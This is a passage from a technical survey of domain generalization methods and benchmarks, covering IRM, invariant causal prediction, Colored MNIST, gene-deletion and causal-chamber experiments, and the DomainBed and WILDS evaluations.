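*Provable domain generalization via invariant-feature subspace recovery* (2022) instead finds the unstable directions in the data and discards them before training a classifier. This can work in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model with linear $f$ because, within one class, the average of the stable features is the same in every domain. Any shift in the class average of the data between domains must therefore come from the unstable features. With one more domain than there are unstable features, and means in general position, these shifts cover all unstable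 directions. Any combination of inputs that none of the shifts affects then depends only on stable features.

In the example with two unstable features, the means (2, 1) and (1, 2) have the same sum, so the sum of the features looks stable until the third domain is added. If the variance $\sigma_e^2$ also differs between two domains, the spread of each class changes in all unstable directions and in no stable ones. Those two domains are then enough to identify the unstable directions, however many unstable features there are, whereas linear IRM would still need more domains than unstable features.

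This procedure assumes that the stable features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. It would discard the cause, $X_1$, in the model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, where the variance of $X_1$ changes from 10 to 20.

### When the stable features determine the label

People who label photographs of cows and camels usually look at the animal, so its shape determines the label and the background adds no further information. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that most datasets labeled by humans are like this, and that IRM helps little on them.

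In a simple version of their problem, the shape $s$ and the background $b$ are each 0 or 1. The label always equals $s$, while $b$ agrees with it in, say, 90% of training cases. A classifier that answers 1 when $s+0.9b$ exceeds 0.95 makes no errors on any of the four combinations. It is therefore optimal in every training domain, however many there are, and passes IRM's test when loss is measured by error rate. But if a new kind of background has the value −1, a cow with $s=1$ scores only 0.1, and the classifier gets it wrong.

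Ahuja and colleagues prove that for linear classification problems of this type, in which a gap separates the two classes in training, ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of stable and unstable features in the test domain also occurs in training, but both fail if the unstable features can take new values. If the *stable* features can take new values, no algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries fit into the gap and the training data do not determine which is right for new cases. Linear regression avoids this problem because the training data determine the whole line.

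The proposed remedy for new values of the unstable features is an information bottleneck, which favours representations that retain as little information as possible while still predicting well. In the example, keeping both shape and background takes 1.47 bits per case. Keeping only the shape takes 1 bit and is just as accurate, so the bottleneck removes the background.

The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the label depends on two random bits and some noise, and a binary symptom predicts the label more accurately than those two bits do. Encoding the symptom takes only 1 bit, while encoding the causes takes 2, so the bottleneck favours the symptom. The invariance constraint excludes the symptom if the symptom's reliability varies between domains.

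Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the two principles works in both situations under certain conditions. When the stable features determine the label, the classes must be separated by a gap in those features, and the stable features must take no values at test time that were absent from training. The unstable features in training must also be a linear function of the stable ones plus independent noise. The result for stable features that do not fully determine the label applies to linear regression and requires more than $2d$ sufficiently different domains for $d$ inputs.

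The practical version of the method adds the variance of the predictor's output to the IRMv1 objective as a rough measure of information. In one synthetic classification task with three training domains, this reduced the test error from 45% to zero. With six domains, the combined method had an error of 43%, while the bottleneck without the invariance penalty had an error of 2%. The practical version therefore does not reliably achieve what the theorem guarantees for the exact version.

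### A coding-rate version

In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (September 2026) examined whether IRM's principle could fix maximal coding rate reduction, a different way of training representations. This method rewards a representation for spreading out the dataset as a whole while keeping each class compact. Researchers have used it to design networks whose layers have explicit mathematical roles.

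The test case has two equally common classes, a stable feature $C$ that always equals the label, and an unstable feature $S$ that disagrees with it in a share $\delta$ of cases. A representation built on $C$ achieves the highest possible coding value. One built only on $S$ falls short of it by

$$\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{1+a}\,\delta(1-\delta)\Big),$$

where $a$ depends on the precision of the coding. This gap is small if $\delta$ is small, and it is the same for $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If $S$ agrees with the label in 99% of training cases and only 1% of test cases, the coding value does not change, but the classifier's error rises from 1% to 99%. The classes remain just as well separated, with their positions swapped.

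To add invariance, Zhou and colleagues require a single linear transformation of the representation to have the best coding value in every training domain, by analogy with IRM's shared classifier. They prove that the representation built on $S$ always satisfies this requirement, even when $\delta$ differs between domains. The coding value depends on how well the classes are separated but not on where each class lies, so a transformation can stay optimal while the meaning of $S$ changes. IRM's original condition is stricter. If $\delta$ is 1% in one domain and 2% in another, $S$ fails that condition because the probability of the label given $S$ changes from 99% to 98%.

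The failure concerns near-optimal solutions. If all four combinations of $C$ and $S$ occur in training, the representation built on $C$ has a strictly higher value, and every exact optimum predicts perfectly in the test domain. It remains open whether gradient descent would reach the representation built on $C$ or the one built on $S$.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition that would guarantee stable prediction. If the distribution of the representation within each class changes by at most $\rho$ between training and test, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event, the classifier's error also changes by at most $\rho$. For the reversal from 99% to 1%, $\rho$ is 0.98, so the bound does not rule out the observed failure.

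## Experiments in which the causal structure is known

When researchers simulate data, or control the physical system that produces it, they know which features are stable and can check whether a method finds them. If it misses them, that is evidence against the method, because the data contained them. Finding them is weaker evidence that the method will work on hospital records or photographs, which may not contain any stable features.

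### Linear simulations

Peters and colleagues randomly generated 100 kinds of linear causal model, with 1,000 datasets for each. They used invariant causal prediction to identify the direct causes of a randomly chosen variable from one block of data without interventions and one block with them. The method kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, as its theory guarantees, while the rates of the six other approaches reached 40% or more. Because it is cautious, however, it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 scenarios. A method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

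Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a larger version of their model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, with ten causes and ten effects. They drew 1,000 samples from three training domains and combined three choices into eight setups:

- A hidden confounder influences the causes, the label and the effects, or there is no confounder.
- The learner sees the features themselves, or an unknown rotation that mixes them.
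- The domains differ in the noise of the label, or in the noise of its effects. In either case the variance is 0.04, 4 and 25 in the three domains.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* measures how close each method came to the true weights on the causes and to zero weight on the effects. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, was more accurate than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight setups, and its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most of them. Invariant causal prediction rejected most features, so it made large errors on the causes and small ones on the effects.

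This comparison puts invariant causal prediction at a disadvantage, because only one of the eight setups meets its assumptions of no confounder, unmixed features and constant noise in the label. IRM's success is more surprising, because its linear theorem does not allow for a confounder and, with 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, requires more than 12 domains.

### Six unit tests

Later tests were less favourable to IRM. In software engineering, a unit test checks one small part of a program in isolation. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed three problems in this spirit:

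- *Causes and effects* is a regression problem much like the model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$.
- *Cows and camels* is a classification problem in which the animal determines the label, but the numbers that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those for the background. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three domains.
- *Small margin* has two classes that lie slightly apart in the stable features, in the same way in every domain. They lie much further apart in the unstable features, but in a direction that changes from domain to domain.

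Each problem also has a rotated version, in which no single input is stable. By default there are five stable features, five unstable ones and three domains with 10,000 examples each. For the test data, Aubin and colleagues shuffle the unstable features among the examples, as in the proof of the worst-case theorem.

The experiments compared ERM and IRMv1 with two other methods, gradient alignment and ANDMask. Gradient alignment penalizes differences between the domains in how the error responds to a change in the model. ANDMask changes the model only in directions that reduce the error in most domains. A reference model, trained on data with the unstable features already shuffled, shows what is achievable. The table gives test errors averaged over the three domains.

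| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | Gradient alignment | ANDMask | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, rotated | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels (% wrong) | 42 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 0 |
| The same, rotated | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Small margin (% wrong) | 48 | 49 | 47 | 34 | 0 |
| The same, rotated | 48 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 0 |

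On the causes-and-effects problem, IRMv1 and ANDMask come close to the reference, but gradient alignment does worse than ERM. No method comes close to the reference on the other two problems. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) tests gradient alignment on those problems but leaves out causes and effects, because the distribution of the label given the stable features changes between that problem's domains.

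The failure on cows and camels agrees with the argument of Ahuja and colleagues that IRM helps little when the stable features fully determine the label. The small-margin problem resembles Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, in which linear IRM needs more domains than there are unstable features, so here it needs six. When Aubin and colleagues varied the number of domains from two to ten, IRMv1 and ANDMask approached the best possible error at about six. Few other experiments match a theorem about IRM so closely. On the rotated version of the problem, ANDMask failed but IRMv1 was unaffected.

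Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that even on linear problems, small changes to the optimal regression weights can make IRMv1 unstable, and that it may then generalize worse than ERM.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses images. MNIST is a widely used collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a problem with one stable and one unstable feature, Colored MNIST, in three steps:

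1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to obtain the final label.
3. Colour the image red or green according to the final label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain.

The digit therefore influences the label, and the label influences the colour, as in the model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$.

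No predictor that uses only the digit can be right more than 75% of the time. Let $D$ be the preliminary label and $f$ the prediction. The flips are independent of the image's shape, so

$$P(f=Y)=0.75\,P(f=D)+0.25\,P(f\neq D)\ \le\ 0.75.$$

This holds in every domain. The rates are the same as in Kamath and colleagues' first two-feature problem, with colour as the unstable feature. A predictor that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time on average in training, but 10% of the time in the test domain.

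In the pooled training data, using both digit and colour is no more accurate than the 85% achieved with colour alone. The colour indicates the right label and the digit the wrong one in $0.25\times0.85\approx21\%$ of images, while the reverse holds in $0.75\times0.15\approx11\%$. The most accurate predictor for the training data therefore always predicts the label indicated by the colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training domains, ten times for each method. The last three rows of the table are theoretical values.

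| Predictor | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best digit-only predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Colour-only predictor | 85% | 10% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM behaves almost as the calculation predicts, though its training accuracy exceeds 85%, which is possible only if the network memorized some of the flipped labels. IRM's test accuracy is about six points below that of the grayscale model, which gets no colour information. Assuming both networks recognized every digit correctly, ERM's predictions matched the digit rather than the colour in about 11% of the test images where the two disagree, and IRM's did in about 88%.

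IRM's network was still not perfectly invariant. Where its output was very high or very low, the probability of the label given that output differed between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples at these extremes to estimate the differences well.

Success on Colored MNIST is not evidence for IRM's particular kind of invariance. The digits and the labels have the same frequencies in all three domains, so a method that matches the distribution of features given the label across domains could in principle do equally well, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge. Such a method would fail if some digits became more common in one domain, even though the relation from digit to label would stay the same.

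### Larger differences between the training domains

The two training domains of Colored MNIST are quite similar. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that larger differences between training domains help any learner, including ERM. They kept the rate of wrong colours at 0.1 in one training domain and raised it in the other, widening the gap from 0.10 to 0.55. ERM's accuracy in the test domain rose from 28% to 56%, while its accuracy in the unchanged training domain fell from 84% to 73%.

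However, the gap itself cannot have helped ERM. ERM ignores which domain an image comes from, so with equally large domains only the average rate of wrong colours matters. Rates of 0 and 0.3 would give the same pooled data as rates of 0.1 and 0.2, although the gap is three times as large. In the experiment, the average changed along with the gap. The colour agreed with the label in 85% of training images at the start and in 62.5% at the end, so it became a worse predictor than the digit.

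Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same problem. They compared three domains, in which the symptom's noise has variances of 1, 2 and 3, with thirty domains in which the variance runs from 1 to 30. If the label's noise has variance 1, pooled least squares gives the symptom a weight of 1/3 with the three domains and about 0.06 with the thirty. Thirty identical domains with a symptom noise variance of 15.5 would also produce the lower weight.

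Their theorems do not support the argument either. They bound the share of domains in which a predictor differs noticeably from the correct one, and the bound shrinks as the allowed difference between domains grows. But the theorems apply to any predictor, even one chosen without looking at the data, and they allow the domains to be identical, so a predictor that is wrong in every domain is a counterexample.

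The gap between the domains' wrong-colour rates could matter for methods that compare domains. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, IRM reached 57.4% accuracy in the test domain and ERM 49.5%. This change also made the colour less reliable on average, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of IRM's accuracy is due to the gap.

### Gene deletions

In biology, experimenters can sometimes test a predicted cause by removing it. Peters and colleagues analyzed the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of unmodified yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. They treated the unmodified samples as one domain and the deletion strains as the other, and used invariant causal prediction to infer which genes influence which.

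To keep the test deletions out of the training data, the researchers divided the deletions into three groups and checked predictions for each group using a model fitted to the other two. They also left out deletions of the gene whose activity they were trying to explain. The method cannot search all subsets of thousands of genes, so a separate algorithm first chose ten candidate causes for each gene, and the method then searched sets of up to three candidates.

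A prediction counted as correct if deleting the supposed cause moved the other gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1% of its values in unmodified yeast. About 9.2% of gene pairs meet this criterion. The method made eight predictions that the available deletions could check, and six were correct. Peters and colleagues also checked the eight strongest predictions of each competing method, and no method got more than two right. Random guessing would get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand tries.

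Peters and colleagues set the significance level so that, if the assumptions held, the chance of even one false cause would be at most 1%. Two apparent errors in eight therefore suggest that the assumptions do not hold exactly, or that the check sometimes misses a real effect. The assumptions could fail, for example, because of hidden variables, nonlinear relations or deletions that disturb other parts of the network.

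In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) applied a stricter test to yeast data of the same size. The activity of both the deleted gene and the affected gene had to lie outside the range of all other measurements. Of about 9.1 million possible pairs, 10,757 (0.1%) passed. They ranked the predictions by how often the method made them on random subsets of the data. The top four were all correct, as were seven of the top 20. On average, 25 random guesses would include 0.03 correct ones.

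These experiments test total effects, but the theory is about direct causes. If deleting gene A changes gene B, which then changes gene C, the prediction that A influences C counts as correct even though A is not a direct cause of C. The results therefore support using the method to choose which genes to delete next, but they do not show that the genes it selects would accurately predict another gene's activity in a new domain.

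### The causal chambers

Physical devices allow a more direct test. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled boxes built for this purpose. One is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and barometers. The other is a light tunnel with coloured lights, two rotating polarizers and light sensors. The computer can set many of the variables, and the physics is well understood. Gamella and colleagues drew a causal graph for each chamber and confirmed its arrows with randomized experiments. The graphs may still lack weak effects, and some hidden confounding remains. For example, the weather influences all the barometers at once.

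In one task, Gamella and colleagues predicted the reading of a light sensor with linear regressions fitted to 100 observations. The red, green and blue light settings cause this reading. Other sensors respond to the same lights, so their readings predict it well but do not cause it. The researchers then changed the lights, the angle of a polarizer and the settings of other sensors.

The regression on the three light settings was the most stable across all these changes. Regressions that included other sensor readings were more accurate on data like the training data, but less accurate when an intervention affected those readings, directly or indirectly. The theory predicts this trade-off, and the experiment shows it in a physical system with real noise. But the experiment does not test whether an algorithm can find the causes, because they were already known from the graph.

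In the other two tasks, the features are effects of the label. In one, a neural network infers the colour of the light from a photograph. In the other, a network infers the position of the wind tunnel's hatch from the air pressure after a short burst from the intake fan. The networks were much less stable than they would be in the theory's ideal case, where the distribution of the features given the label stays the same. Just increasing the number of readings that the barometer averages could make the pressure network fail, even though the air in the tunnel behaved as before.

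Finding the causal graph from data was difficult. Two algorithms recovered the strong, roughly linear effects of the light settings but did poorly on the nonlinear effect of the polarizers and the weak effects of small additional lamps. A third algorithm, designed for time series, did about as well as random guessing on wind tunnel data.

The chambers also show how simulations can mislead. Gamella and colleagues tested whether another algorithm could find the formula that relates the polarizers' angles to the light that passes through. On simulated data with Gaussian noise, it found the correct formula in all five runs. On real measurements, the formula it returned depended strongly on the random starting point.

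*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested methods that try to learn causal variables from raw data such as images. It reports that most of them failed even on simulated data from a simple process. Some also depend on assumptions about how the causal variables produce the observed data, and these assumptions did not hold in the real system.

### Which results depend on tuning

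The most important hyperparameter in IRM (a setting the user chooses before training) is $\lambda$, the weight of the invariance penalty. In the linear simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using one of the three training domains. They do not say how they chose the hyperparameters for Colored MNIST.

This matters because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training domains of Colored MNIST. A colour-only predictor is right at least 80% of the time in each, and a digit-only predictor at most 75%. Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy on new images from these domains therefore favours a value that lets the network use colour. Using accuracy in the worse of the two domains does not help. Nor can the user train on one domain and choose $\lambda$ on the other, because IRM needs at least two training domains to detect that the relation between colour and label changes.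 Choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy in the test domain would solve the problem but break the rule that this domain supplies no data.

In Zheng and Teng's experiment with the original training domains, IRM was 85.2% and 82.1% accurate in the training conditions but only 15.2% accurate in the test domain, below ERM's 28.3%, as one would expect from a network that relies on colour. A second variant of IRM in the same experiment reached 42.8%. Tuning may not explain the whole difference from the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, because Zheng and Teng's networks were also worse at reading digits. Their grayscale model reached only 64.5%, compared with 73.0% in the original experiment.

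Tuning for accuracy on data like the pooled training data cannot correct ERM's failure on Colored MNIST, because predicting from colour is the best strategy for that data.

IRM can succeed without tuning on the test domain. In the unit tests, Aubin and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and kept the one with the lowest error on new data from the training domains, where the unstable features were still useful. They repeated this procedure 50 times. IRMv1 still came close to the reference on the cause-and-effect problem, and on the small-margin problem once there were enough domains.

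In the gene experiments, the number of correct predictions depended on the settings, but the method always did better than chance. Peters and colleagues normally discarded a gene if no set of candidate causes fitted well. When they relaxed this requirement, the method got nine of 21 predictions right, instead of six of eight. With a different algorithm for choosing the candidates, it got five of eight right under the original requirement and eight of 17 under the relaxed one.

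For one of the graph-finding algorithms in the light tunnel, Gamella and colleagues reported the settings that came closest to the true graph. A user who doesn't know the true graph could not choose settings this way. The light-sensor regressions avoid this problem because ordinary least squares has no penalty weight to choose.

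## Benchmarks with held-out domains

When the causal structure of the data is unknown, researchers cannot check whether a method has found the stable features. They can only measure how well it predicts in a domain it was not trained on, so benchmarks hold out one domain of an existing dataset for testing. PACS, for example, contains pictures of the same seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, holding out each style in turn, and average the four accuracies.

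In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) call this strategy a compromise made necessary by the small number of domains. Four test domains provide only four observations of how domains vary, however many pictures each contains. Averaging accuracy across domains also hides the weakest result. In one large comparison, models trained with ERM correctly classified 97.2% of photographs, 84.7% of paintings, 80.8% of cartoons and 79.3% of sketches, an average of 85.5%. Benchmark tables usually rank methods by such averages, although the causal theorems are about the worst case.

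### Choosing a model without test data

In ordinary machine learning, one tries many settings, such as different penalty strengths or lengths of training, and keeps the model that does best on held-back data from the distribution of interest. In domain generalization, no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat the choice of settings as part of the learning problem, and consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for making it. They compare three rules:

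- *Training-domain validation* holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on these data. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and averages their accuracies on the omitted domains. The best settings are then used to train on all of the training domains. This rule assumes that training and test domains come from one population and that average accuracy is the goal.
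- *Test-domain validation* picks the settings with the highest accuracy on data from the test domain. It breaks the rules of the problem, so it can only indicate what better selection might achieve. To limit the leak, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz check each setting once, at the end of training.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task, but each trial model has one fewer domain to learn from. This matters when there are only two or three domains, because the best settings for learning from two may not be the best for three.

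### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and selection rules. The version they published in 2021 compares 14 methods, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST consist of coloured and rotated handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet vary in picture style, VLCS combines several photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. For each method and test domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

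The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets for three of the methods and accuracy on Colored MNIST for two of them. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features across the training domains.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
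| Test-domain validation | 68.7 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

CORAL has the highest average under every rule, but its lead over ERM is small. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although in their own table CORAL leads by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. None of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant, but with only three repetitions, a significance test could easily miss a small improvement.

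The rule for choosing settings makes a bigger difference than the method, changing ERM's average by up to 5.5 points. On Colored MNIST, IRM beats ERM by ten points when the settings are chosen with test data, but by only half a point with training-domain validation.

The Colored MNIST averages also combine very different results. Only one of the three possible test domains, the one with reversed colours, can reveal the failure the dataset was designed to show. When it is the test domain, the best predictor for the training data uses colour and is right 10% of the time. When it is among the training domains, colour is a poor predictor in the pooled data, so the best predictor uses the digit and is right 75% of the time. The average over the three test domains is 53%, close to ERM's 51.5%.

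Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, a larger gain than any of the specialized methods gave. Such differences can make published results misleading. The method RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS, above ERM's 85.5%, but reached only 85.2% in DomainBed.

Similar scores do not show that the methods learned similar things from the domains. Many methods reduce to ERM when their penalty weight is close to zero, so a selection rule can produce a tie with ERM by picking a near-zero weight, which effectively removes the part of the method under test.

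### Natural shifts and tables of data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that these datasets were realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* from shifts that occur in actual applications, including tissue images from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different years and regions. Standard training did much worse outside the training distribution than inside it, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim take both DomainBed and WILDS to show that existing methods do not consistently improve on ERM under a uniform protocol.

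Both benchmarks left out most of the data used for decisions about credit or medical treatment, which usually come as tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such tables. Here, too, models that were more accurate on data like the training data tended to be more accurate after the shift. Some robust methods narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but they were less accurate on data like the training data. Tables are also useful for testing causal claims, because researchers can often judge which columns might cause the label.

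### Comparisons from 2026

The largest recent comparison covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets, choosing all settings by training-domain validation. The table shows the percentage accuracy averaged over the test domains. The last column is for a model trained on the test domain itself, which indicates the room for improvement.

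| Task and inputs | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens (video, sound) | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits the sentiment task, but not fault diagnosis, where the gain was eight points. The third column does overstate what a user could expect, because it shows the best method for each task, chosen after the test results were known. For example, the method that did best on the kitchen videos came last in fault diagnosis, slightly below ERM.

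JAT and MOOSA were more consistent, with higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and inputs that Dong and colleagues tested with several training domains. JAT, which matches features across domains much as Ganin and colleagues did, improved accuracy by 0.5 to 4.1 points. MOOSA, which adds exercises such as reconstructing one kind of input from another, improved it by 1.0 to 8.3 points. So in these data, enforcing invariance with JAT helped a little, but MOOSA, which is based on a different idea, usually helped more.

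In medical imaging, artificially varying the training images can make a large difference. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) compared methods for outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans. They used the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines and is 100 for a perfect match. Over six datasets, ERM averaged 48.8. GIN+IPA, which passes training images through random filters and mixes the results, averaged 58.0. Nearly half of this improvement came from a single dataset, where the score rose from 25.3 to 50.3. On prostate scans from different hospitals, it rose only from 83.0 to 84.1. MixStyle, which mixes the statistics of features inside the network, averaged 48.9, about the same as ERM.

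### Accuracy on the line

ERM may perform well either because invariance contributes little on real data or because most benchmarks contain no shift that would give a stable predictor an advantage.

Support for the first explanation comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who evaluated more than 3,000 models. For each model, they plotted accuracy on the training distribution against accuracy on a shifted one, using a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points lie close to a straight line. The fit, $R^2$, was 0.996 for a recreated test set of the image collection ImageNet, and 0.984 for the satellite images in WILDS, where the training images were from 2002–2013 and the test images from 2016–2018. ($R^2$ is 1 if all points lie exactly on the line.)

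The line is usually below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy when the domain changes. But the drop is much more predictable than one would expect from the loose distance bounds of Ben-David and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, changing the model's settings, the amount of data or the length of training moved models along the line but not away from it. If this were true everywhere, the best way to prepare for a new domain would be to improve accuracy in the old ones.

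The tissue images in WILDS are an exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on a new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

### When a benchmark can favour stable predictors

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) defend the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a benchmark misspecified if its shifts do not change unstable relations in a way that harms the predictors relying on them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that relied on chest tubes to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays, although doctors insert the tubes after the diagnosis. Testing the model at a hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung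 already have a tube would not expose this mistake.

For a benchmark to separate stable from unstable predictors, the unstable relations must reverse in the test domain or become sufficiently weak, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. The simple model with a cause $X_1$ and a symptom $X_2$ shows how much weaker "sufficiently" can mean. Take predictors of the form $(1-w)X_1+wX_2$, where $w$ is the weight on the symptom. If the symptom's noise has variance $t$, the error is

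$$(1-w)^2+w^2t.$$

With $t=1$ in training, ERM chooses $w=1/2$ and the causal predictor has $w=0$.

| Weight on the symptom | Error in training ($t=1$) | Error at $t=1.5$ | Error at $t=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 1.13 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 2.50 |

At $t=1.5$, the symptom is less reliable than in training, but the predictors that use it more still have lower errors. The ranking is therefore the same as in training, with ERM first. At $t=9$, the ranking reverses. ERM does have lower error than the causal predictor in a test domain where $t$ is below 3, but this result provides no evidence about domains with larger shifts.

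In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues prove that a benchmark that meets their condition should not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution. Most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets they examined do show this correlation, so by this criterion those datasets cannot measure the benefit of removing unstable features. The researchers list the few datasets that are well specified and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new ones.

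Many image benchmarks fail the condition. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test domain contains new kinds of features, from correlation shift, where features the model has already seen relate differently to the label. Holding out the sketches in PACS mainly produces a diversity shift. Sketches look different from photographs, but drawing style barely predicts whether the object is a dog or a guitar, so there is no misleading relation to remove. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets contain no explicit spurious correlations between domain and label.

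A benchmark can be a poor test of stability even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are not positively correlated on it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the correlation can become negative when models memorize wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features. In that case, the benchmark might penalize models for memorizing labels rather than for relying on unstable features.

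A positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide failures within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. The groups were semantically coherent, which suggests that many of the failures have a common cause and that the search did not just pick out examples by chance.

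Invariance methods do not always clearly win where the condition is met, which makes the dispute harder to settle. In the clinical data of *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), they beat ERM significantly only when the researchers added an extremely strong artificial correlation and reversed it in the test domain. ERM then did worse than guessing. The other methods did better, but were still far behind a model trained without the correlation. One possible reason, given by Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, is that features can be invariant across the training domains without being invariant in an unseen one.

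Benchmarks designed around spurious correlations also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the best method on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the bird's type, is the second-worst on NICO++. Most benchmarks cannot show the value of invariance, but current methods also often fail to achieve invariance even where it would help.

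### Overlap with pretraining data

Benchmarks can also be too easy because the test domain is not really new. Except on the digit datasets, DomainBed uses networks pretrained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. When photographs are the held-out domain in PACS, the network has therefore already seen many photographs. This may be one reason ERM scored 97.2% on photographs and only 79.3% on sketches, though photographs may also be easier to classify.

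The problem is greater for models such as CLIP, which learns from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP classifies images in the standard datasets with high accuracy without any training on the benchmark, but *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may already contain similar images. The paper also finds that the domains within a standard benchmark are not well separated. Its harder test is to train CLIP further on ImageNet and then evaluate it on a wider range of datasets, with larger visual differences and new classes.

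The more direct approach is to remove the overlap between training and test domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes training sets drawn from LAION, a large web collection, that contain either only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings and paintings. Drawings are therefore a new style for CLIP models trained only on the photographs. Much of CLIP's usual accuracy on such styles depended on having seen examples of them in training. Web-scale training therefore leaves fewer domains unseen, but prediction in those that remain unseen is still difficult.

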